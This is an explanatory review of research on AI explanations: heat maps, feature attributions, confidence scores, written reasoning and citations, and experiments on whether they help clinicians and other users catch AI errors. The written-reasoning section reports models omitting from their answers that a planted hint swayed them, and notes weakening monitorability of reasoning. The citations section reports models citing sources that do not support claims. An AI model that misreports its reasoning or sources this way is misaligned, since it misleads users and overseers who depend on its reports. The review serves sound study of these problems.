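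*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an error that no map of the image itself could explain. A network had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training images, so it classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but the error came from the missing patch. The researchers found this cause by identifying the training image that most influenced the prediction, then mapping which part of that image mattered.

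Ranking past cases by influence is one way to produce example-based explanations. A simpler way is to find the past cases whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the current case. Adebayo and Muelly's team also tested influence rankings and found that they exposed a cue only if the tester knew which images to examine.

Medical models have used many real cues of this kind. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains, surgical skin markings and the letters that label left and right on an X-ray. A radiologist might recognise any of these under a heat map. But models can also predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, and a heat map that highlighted the cue wouldn't let the experts see it.

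### What attributions cannot guarantee

SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions are not guaranteed to show how a prediction would change if an input changed. A large positive score for temperature, for example, does not guarantee that a higher temperature would mean a higher predicted risk, though readers naturally assume so. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, which include these two. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for the reference cases. It is *linear* if, when the inputs act separately, each gets the attribution it would have on its own.

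The problem can occur even with a single input. Suppose two models estimate risk from temperature, with a reference patient at 37°C. Both give a risk of 10 at 37°C and 40 at 39°C, so a complete method must attribute +30 to temperature for a patient at 39°C. Risk rises steadily with temperature in one model, but in the other it peaks at 38.5°C and is already falling at 39°C. The two models therefore receive the same attribution, even though a slightly higher temperature would raise the risk in the first and lower it in the second.

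The theorem extends this to any two guesses about how a model behaves near a given case. If the user has only the attribution to go on, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Each term is the worst-case probability of a correct verdict, one when the first guess is true and the other when the second is. Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof assumes that the model is flexible, as most neural networks are, and that the reference cases are some distance from the case in question. It doesn't apply to linear models, and because it covers only the worst case, it can't show how often attributions mislead in practice.

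Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at identifying whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. On tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME could do better. On images, no method beat chance, though this may matter less because the test treated single pixels as features, and people don't read heat maps pixel by pixel.

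The researchers recommend testing the model directly. A developer who wonders whether a watermark affects the diagnosis can cover it and run the model again. This is more reliable than reading an attribution, but it still gives information about the model's behaviour, not the patient's disease.

Correlated inputs also make attributions unstable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring correlated inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions, and suggests scoring them in groups. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. Their example is a lender whose model uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can change which of the two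 ranks higher.

Rankings of inputs by importance were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models reduces the instability to below 1%, but it leaves equally informative inputs tied. The rankings cover whole datasets, so the 68% figure may not apply to explanations of single decisions.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Another test checks whether a heat map covers the region a radiologist would mark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes how a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions. All seven did worse than radiologists, according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*. The published study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short on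 small findings and those with complex shapes, and did better when the model was more confident.

An earlier paper, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), compared heat maps for collapsed lungs with a baseline that was the same for every patient, the average of the outlines drawn on other patients' X-rays. The baseline scored 0.142 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The best heat-map method scored 0.224, and most did no better than the baseline. A network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404.

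Some results are more favorable to heat maps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. By one measure, Grad-CAM heat maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used chest X-rays to test several models that answer questions about images in ordinary language. They mostly examined maps of "attention", the internal weights that govern how much each part of the image feeds into the answer. No map placed more than 22% of its total inside the radiologists' outlines. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary X-ray classifier also reached only about 21%, even though it did better than the researchers' control comparison.

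In their more informative occlusion test, they greyed out each of 256 squares in turn and recorded how much the answer shifted. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation between attention and this effect was between −0.17 and −0.05, and on another dataset it was about +0.06. The maps therefore showed almost nothing about which parts of the image affected the answer. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, yet the software could still draw an attention map for it.

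According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), filling pixels with a fixed value can distort the result of an occlusion test, since the altered images may look unlike anything in the model's training data. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and never got a positive correlation in their main test, so this distortion probably doesn't explain their finding.

Using radiologists' markings as the standard also has a deeper problem. If a model uses a hospital tag, a faithful map should mark the tag and miss the disease. Akter and colleagues show how far faithfulness to the model and agreement with the markings can diverge. They trained a network to classify brain tumours, then retrained it so that its Grad-CAM maps stayed consistent when they flipped or cropped the scan. After retraining, the share of scans in which the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27%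 to 36%.

The maps did not become clearly more faithful. When the researchers restored pixels in order of importance, the retrained network's map did better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better). When they deleted pixels in that order, it did worse (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). A third measure didn't change. The test used only one dataset and one random seed, but it suggests that developers who train their heat maps to land on the lesion may make the maps more persuasive without changing how the model works.

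### Confidence scores

Calibration is easier to measure, because it only requires comparing stated confidence with how often the answers are right. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

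Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a system answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

Confidence scores help people find errors only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee that. This system got 72 out of 100 answers right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 72%, its ECE would be zero, but a doctor could not use the scores to pick out any of the 28 mistakes.

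Neural networks tend to be overconfident, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Developers can reduce this by rescaling the confidence scores after training, but the correction is fitted to the patients whose data they used.

A model can become miscalibrated when it is used on a different population, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose a test flags 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, so a flag is right 67% of the time. In a screening programme where only 20 of every 1,000 people have it, the test flags 16 of them and 98 healthy people, so a flag is right 14% of the time. The displayed confidence will still be 67% unless someone recalibrates it with local outcomes.

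Language models can state their confidence as part of an answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the probabilities they stated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence, but two scored better than the human tester. Scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better.

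A model's stated confidence can help predict whether it will succeed, even on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8 on the bell-curve model, so stated confidence is useful, but many confident attempts still fail.

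### Written reasoning

A language model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its answer, and nothing in the process ensures that the reasoning describes what led to the answer. In the standard test, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, so researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it, as faithful reasoning should.

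Many models generate a long passage of "thinking" before a shorter answer, and the two can differ greatly. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 12 models with downloadable weights acknowledged the hint in their thinking in 87.5% of cases, but in their answer text in only 28.6%. A professional who sees only the answer would usually not know that the hint had mattered.

These percentages are rough because they come from counting keywords. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automated methods of judging the same kind of test put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning. That paper's experiments used fairly small models.

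Developers also rely on written reasoning when they use one AI system to monitor another. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Citations

Systems that cite documents usually search for relevant passages first and add them to the model's input. A citation after a sentence suggests that the model took the claim from that passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this by sorting claims into those that came from the supplied passages and those that came from the model's memory. In the four larger models tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, although the passages could not support them. Such claims were a minority, 199 against 1,402 from the passages, and when the models used a passage, they generally cited the right one.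 A reader has to open the source to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

Audits of whether cited sources support a model's claims give varied results. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested newer models on unsolved biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A language model made these judgments, and a different model put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%. Unsolved questions are also a harsh test, because no paper fully answers them.

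Requiring an exact quotation lets software rule out misquotation by confirming that the words appear in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined whether the confirmed quotations supported the clinical claims beside them.

| Model | Claims under 25 words, strict standard | All claims, strict standard | All claims, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 36.2% | 87.4% |
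| gpt-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 62.4% | 99.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 80.9% | 79.0% | 99.8% |

Almost every quotation from the two newer models was at least relevant, but many did not support the whole claim. Claim length explains part of the difference between the two models. They were nearly equal on short claims, but gpt-5.4-mini wrote more long claims, which are harder for a single quotation to support fully. Developers could make citations easier to check by having models write shorter claims.

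### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

Tests of the model alone cannot measure how often a disclosure helps readers catch an error. Suppose a network mistakes the shadow of a nipple on a chest X-ray for a lung nodule. A perfectly faithful heat map would mark the shadow. One radiologist might recognise the shadow and reject the diagnosis, while another might accept it because the marked spot is a plausible place for a nodule. A citation can also help a reader catch an error even when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A language model might answer from memory and cite a guideline it did not use, yet a doctor who opens the guideline may find the sentence that proves the answer wrong.

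## Experiments with heat maps and feature weights

In the most informative experiments on heat maps, all participants get the same advice, some of it wrong, and a randomly chosen group also sees the heat map. Some experimenters recorded enough to calculate both how often people followed correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, but others recorded only accuracy.

### A flaw in plain view

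In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, as a baseline. Six came with them, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions without heat maps.

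According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained one of the biased models to predict patients' ages from their X-rays, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In one case the heat map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where bone density reflects age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, which the patient didn't have.

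| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which is compatible with a moderate benefit but not with a full recovery.

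This result is disappointing because, according to the information argument, a heat map can help readers who know the task, and every clinician knows where the lungs are. One possible reason is that heat maps often highlight areas outside the diseased one even when the diagnosis is right, so clinicians who expect this have little reason to treat it as a warning. Another is that some clinicians didn't realise what a highlighted collar bone implied about the model. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Its main outcome was accuracy across the three diagnoses, which doesn't show how often clinicians followed a particular prediction.

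### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them trainees, to grade brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans. The doctors classified each tumour as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower grade. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's grade, and a final time after seeing a heat map. Because the study recorded all three answers, both reliance figures are available. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

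| | Average accuracy | Agreed with AI when it was right | Disagreed with AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% | 576 of 670 (86%) | 50 of 89 (56%) | 1.23 | −0.46 |
| With the AI's grade | 87.7% | 612 of 670 (91%) | 42 of 89 (47%) | 1.29 | −0.72 |
| With grade and heat map | 88.5% | 616 of 670 (92%) | 43 of 89 (48%) | 1.36 | −0.72 |

Seeing the AI's grade made the doctors more accurate, mainly because they deferred to it. They changed 44 answers after seeing the grade, always to match the AI, and 36 of those changes were correct. Their ability to discriminate between cases, measured by d′, barely rose, while their response criterion, c, fell sharply. Adding the heat map then had almost no further effect.

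The heat map prompted only 13 changes, of which four, or 31%, were wrong. After the bare grade, 18% of changes were wrong, but 13 changes are too few to establish a difference. The errors that doctors shared with the AI are more informative. Doctor and AI shared an error in 47 readings before the heat map appeared. The map led doctors to correct three of these errors and to make two new ones.

All 89 readings with wrong advice came from three scans, and Jin and colleagues raise a question about the reference diagnosis of one scan that counted as an AI error. They also acknowledge that the order of events may have hidden a benefit, because doctors who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

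Unfaithful heat maps probably don't explain the result, because the team compared 16 methods of making them and chose SmoothGrad, which best reflected the network's behaviour. The doctors complained that the map showed a location but not what was there or why it mattered. One wondered whether a highlighted patch was dead tissue at the tumour's core, then noticed a larger area of dead tissue that the map had not highlighted. Even a sensible map can be useless for grading the tumour. If it highlights the tumour's edge, the surgeon learns only that the network used the tumour region, which it should do whatever the grade.

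Two-thirds of the doctors asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, and they were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI. Prioritising disagreements is a sensible use of limited attention, but it leaves errors that the doctor and the AI share largely unexamined. On average, the doctors rated how well the heat maps matched their own judgement at 6.1 out of 10.

People in these studies often rate explanations fairly well even when the explanations don't improve their performance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They found that feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effect on decisions was less clear.

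### Nonsense reasons for an insulin dose

A harsher test is to replace the explanation with nonsense and see whether anyone behaves differently. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Alongside the dose, the system lists the ten items that contributed most, including pairs of inputs that act together. It calculates their weights with an extension of Shapley's formula.

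Eight clinicians, four of them junior, chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and the list of reasons. Three specialists supplied the reference doses.

| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With dose and reasons | 0.89 | 8.49 |

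The clinicians did significantly better when shown the dose and the reasons for it than when working alone, but not significantly better than when shown only the dose. They all went through the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for part of the gain.

For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the feature weights so that they were matched to the wrong inputs, but kept the recommended doses the same. Experts confirmed that none of the shuffled explanations made clinical sense. The researchers did not warn the clinicians. The AI's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all among junior clinicians.

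So the clinicians read the reasons, whereas the people judging hotel reviews did better even with random highlights. But the shuffled reasons carried no information about whether a dose was right, so anyone who moved away from a good dose because of them made a new mistake, underreliance.

It is hard to tell how often that happened because He and colleagues measured benefit with a single score that combined accuracy and confidence. A doctor who reads a nonsensical justification and becomes less sure of the dose is reacting sensibly, but that loss of confidence counts as harm under this score. The study had eight clinicians and ten cases, so the result is best taken as evidence that an explanation's content can influence professionals, for better or worse.

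Good reasons may make a bad dose seem credible, just as bad reasons can discredit a good one. The team had penalised weights that conflicted with clinical knowledge, to make the system's reasons look medically sound. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3 and his blood glucose after lunch had gone up from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this combination a negative weight, as if it were a reason for less insulin, and the revised explanation gave it a positive weight.

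Specialists judged 74.3% of the revised items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the revisions changed only the explanations, not the model that calculates the doses. If that model did respond to the combination in the wrong direction, the original explanation would have given the clinician a useful warning, which the revision removed.

### Trust, responsibility and used cars

An explanation can also affect how people see the AI itself. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 online participants who were not professionals. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could revise their answer after seeing an AI's. A randomly chosen 102 participants also saw SHAP weights for the car's features.

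The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its input data until it was right only half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that splits the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches into three paths:

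- directly: −0.255
- through trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
- through giving the AI responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

On balance, perceived transparency went with more harmful switches, and so with more overreliance (+0.173, adding up all the paths). People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. Among people with equal trust who gave the AI equal responsibility, however, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Overall, perceived transparency also went with more helpful switches, by almost the same amount (+0.174), as would be expected if people were deferring to the AI more.

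The account is plausible, but the experiment's support for it is weaker than it looks from these figures. Participants were randomly assigned to see the SHAP weights or not, but their perception of the AI as transparent was not randomised, and the weights raised it only modestly. The correlation between seeing the weights and making harmful switches was 0.105, which would arise by chance fairly often in a sample of 200 (p is about 0.14). For helpful switches it was 0.039. Seeing the weights therefore had no clear effect on either kind of switch.

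The paths show which attitudes and behaviours were correlated, but the causation could be reversed. Someone who had already adopted several of the AI's answers might credit it with more competence and responsibility when asked afterwards.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence for heat maps comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, in at most 35 minutes. All saw an AI score from 0 (defective) to 100 (faultless), and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. In a second experiment with the same design, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven.

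| | Follows right advice | Rejects wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 2.61 | −0.21 |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4.06 | −0.17 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 0.79 | −0.20 |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 0.94 | −0.45 |

In the factory, workers who saw heat maps followed more of the AI's correct advice and rejected more of its wrong advice than workers who saw only its score. They took no longer, at about five seconds per image, and found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the score-only group. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the AI alone.

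The radiologists also became more accurate, but for a different reason. They followed more of the right advice but also rejected less of the wrong advice, and on the bell-curve model most of the change was greater deference to the AI. Senoner and colleagues conclude that heat maps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, which is true of the factory workers but not of the radiologists.

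Deferring more to the AI still helped the radiologists overall. If all errors count equally, their gain from right advice outweighs their loss from wrong advice whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time, and it was right on nine in ten X-rays.

The rejection rates are based on very few AI errors. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. A different five errors might have produced quite different rates, particularly for the radiologists, whose rate fell by only seven points, a drop for which the paper reports no significance test.

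Highlighting part of an image may by itself raise trust in an AI's advice. Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, showed physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. On one measure, the physicians trusted the advice more when the AI highlighted part of the X-ray than when it presented similar cases, whether or not the advice was correct.

Other favourable studies can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when the advice came from an AI and included a mark on the X-ray. But all the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted everything would have had a perfect score.

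*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that participants caught about 60% of infections with AI support but only 10% with a standard clinical rule. The gain was equally large whether the AI came with feature contributions or figures on its performance, so the contributions probably added little.

### Checking the answer or checking the reason

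A person can usually see a defect on a circuit board, such as a missing component, once she knows where to look, but finding it among dozens of parts in ten seconds is hard. Every worker also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, as Senoner and colleagues mention in an earlier version of their paper. The heat map, much like the path drawn in the maze, shows the worker where to look, so she can compare that spot with the same spot on the picture and decide whether they match. If the AI has mistaken dust for a defect, she can see the dust.

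When the researchers repeated the factory task with online workers who had no inspection experience, heat maps improved their average accuracy on good and defective boards by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points among the factory staff. This would count against the information argument if the task had required much prior knowledge, but the reference picture may have given novices most of what they needed.

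A radiologist can inspect the marked spot on a chest X-ray, but a faint shadow may remain ambiguous even after close inspection. There is often no single spot or number that an expert could inspect to determine whether a glioma's grade or an insulin dose is correct.

Anyone could easily see that the biased pneumonia model's heat map highlighted the bones, but this discredited only the model's reason for its prediction. The patient might still have had pneumonia, so the clinician had to make the diagnosis from the rest of the case, with a wrong prediction already in mind.

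The same division can appear within a single task. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used an AI system that works out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them catch local errors, because they could look at the lesions, but it did not help them find errors in how the system combined those lesions into an overall stage.

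Besides giving people something to inspect, the factory experiment used a more accurate AI than the one the radiologists used. Its heat maps also marked departures from a normal board, which makes them closer to a second defect detector than to a map of what influenced a diagnosis. None of these experiments changed one of these features while holding the others fixed, so the importance of having something to inspect is inferred from comparing quite different tasks.

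Even where a heat map suits the task, it may help more with false alarms than with oversights. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps. They improved only on healthy X-rays, correctly clearing about 77% with heat maps and 68% without. When an AI misses a lesion, its heat map may not mark any spot to inspect, and errors of that kind did the most damage among the British mammogram readers.

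## Experiments with confidence scores

Suppose an AI gives a patient an 80% probability of having a disease, and the doctor has a blood test that the AI did not see. The result is six times likelier in people without the disease than in people with it. She can combine the two by working in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(finding if diseased) / P(finding if not diseased)

1. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1.
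2. The finding counts against the disease, so she divides by six. The odds fall to 4 to 6, or 2 to 3.
3. Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%.

The disease is now less likely than not, and she has grounds of her own for rejecting the recommendation.

The same calculation goes wrong if the AI had already used the blood test. Its score without the test would have been 24 to 1, or 96%, and the test result lowered it to 80%. Dividing the odds by six again gives 40%, when the right answer is still 80%. A confidence score therefore helps most when the expert knows what information the model used. The score also has to be calibrated, and the factor of six has to hold among patients whose scans look like this one.

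### Deferring to a high score

People respond to confidence scores. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, workers gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

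When workers could see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer much more often if confidence was above 80%. They otherwise switched about equally often whether the model was confident or not. Showing the score did not make their final answers more accurate.

The workers' own accuracy explains why. They were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and at every level of confidence it was more often the AI. A worker who wanted the highest score should therefore have accepted all the AI's advice. The confidence scores correctly identified the cases where the AI was more likely to be wrong, but even in those cases the workers' own answers were wrong more often.

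In one version of the experiment, the researchers withheld marital status, the most informative item, from the model but showed it to the workers, labelled "extra information for you". This put the workers in a position like that of the doctor with the blood test, but it made no significant difference to how often they switched or how accurate they were. The extra item could help them only a little, because the model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without it. The remaining items evidently carried much of the same information.

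In another version, workers had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI before seeing its answer. High scores encouraged them to hand it over just as much. A person who accepts an answer without seeing it cannot be checking it. Her reliance may be sensible if the scores are good, but it rests entirely on the system's estimate of its own accuracy. A score supports an independent check only indirectly, by helping her choose which cases to examine more closely.

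Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also gave nine other workers bar charts of Shapley attributions instead of confidence scores. These workers switched to the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence, as did workers who saw only the answer. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Clinicians gained far more in a study of skin lesions, though perhaps for a similar reason. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 302 readers from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists. The readers chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of several kinds of support. When they saw the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither a single probability of cancer nor a gallery of similar images improved their accuracy.

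The single figure gave the chance that a lesion was malignant, but the readers had to choose a specific diagnosis. A lesion with an 84% chance of being malignant could still be any of three cancers or precancers. The seven probabilities covered the specific diagnoses, but they also revealed which one the AI ranked highest. No group saw that top diagnosis without the numbers, so the experiment can't show how much of the 13-point gain came from the scores and how much from learning the AI's answer.

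Readers switched to the AI's top diagnosis more readily when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their own choice, and they mostly kept their own diagnosis only when the AI ranked it second or third. In a later experiment with the same seven diagnoses, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports that probabilities raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. That is a large improvement for patients, but the AI alone scored 81%, so deference to it could account for the whole gain.

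### Why radiologists gained little

An experiment with professional radiologists gave a more discouraging result. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never used. The reference answer was the pooled opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

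The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gave the patient with the condition the higher score 85% of the time. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 88%. When the radiologists had the AI's scores, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to that verdict.

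The average conceals two opposite effects. The scores helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. An ideal reader would never do worse with more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in how the radiologists combined the AI's view with their own. The model that fitted best was

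log-odds after = 0.26 × (AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

where the AI's evidence is the log-odds of its score minus the log-odds of the condition's overall frequency.

The first of two errors is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, about a quarter of what it would deserve if it were wholly new. This error alone would not make their assessments worse, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

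Their second error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 40%, and the AI's score is 30%. If both figures are based on the same faint shadow, the AI's lower one is, if anything, a reason for her to lower hers. But if she treats the score as separate evidence, it counts in favour of the condition, because 30% is three times the usual frequency. With the weights above, she would raise her estimate to 50%. In the data, when the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where the ideal reader would have lowered them.

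The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and had shown them 50 examples of its output. So to use a score properly, people need to know what information the model used, but they also have to work out how much of that evidence they have already counted, which a percentage doesn't show. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to do this, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's score.

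These results depend on the specialists' verdict being a good standard, but they held under several other ways of constructing that standard, including one restricted to clear-cut cases. The radiologists also differed, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

### How sure the user already is

A user's own confidence strongly affects whether she takes an AI's advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The students answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, either a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model. They could revise both their answer and their rating after each of these steps.

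| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence didn't rise until they read the explanation, which did not make them more accurate. The explanation also didn't help them tell good advice from bad. When the AI was right, 65% of the students' answers were right before the explanation and 62% after it. When the AI was wrong, 34% were right both before and after.

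Among students who disagreed with the AI, those with the lowest confidence adopted its answer 82% of the time and those with the highest 36%. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting it by about 42%. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but the pattern fits the skin-lesion study. There, experts who disagreed with the AI switched in 54% of cases when they were unsure and 30% when they were confident. The unsure experts gained 13 points of accuracy from the AI and the confident ones gained nothing. (The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly the readers answered.)

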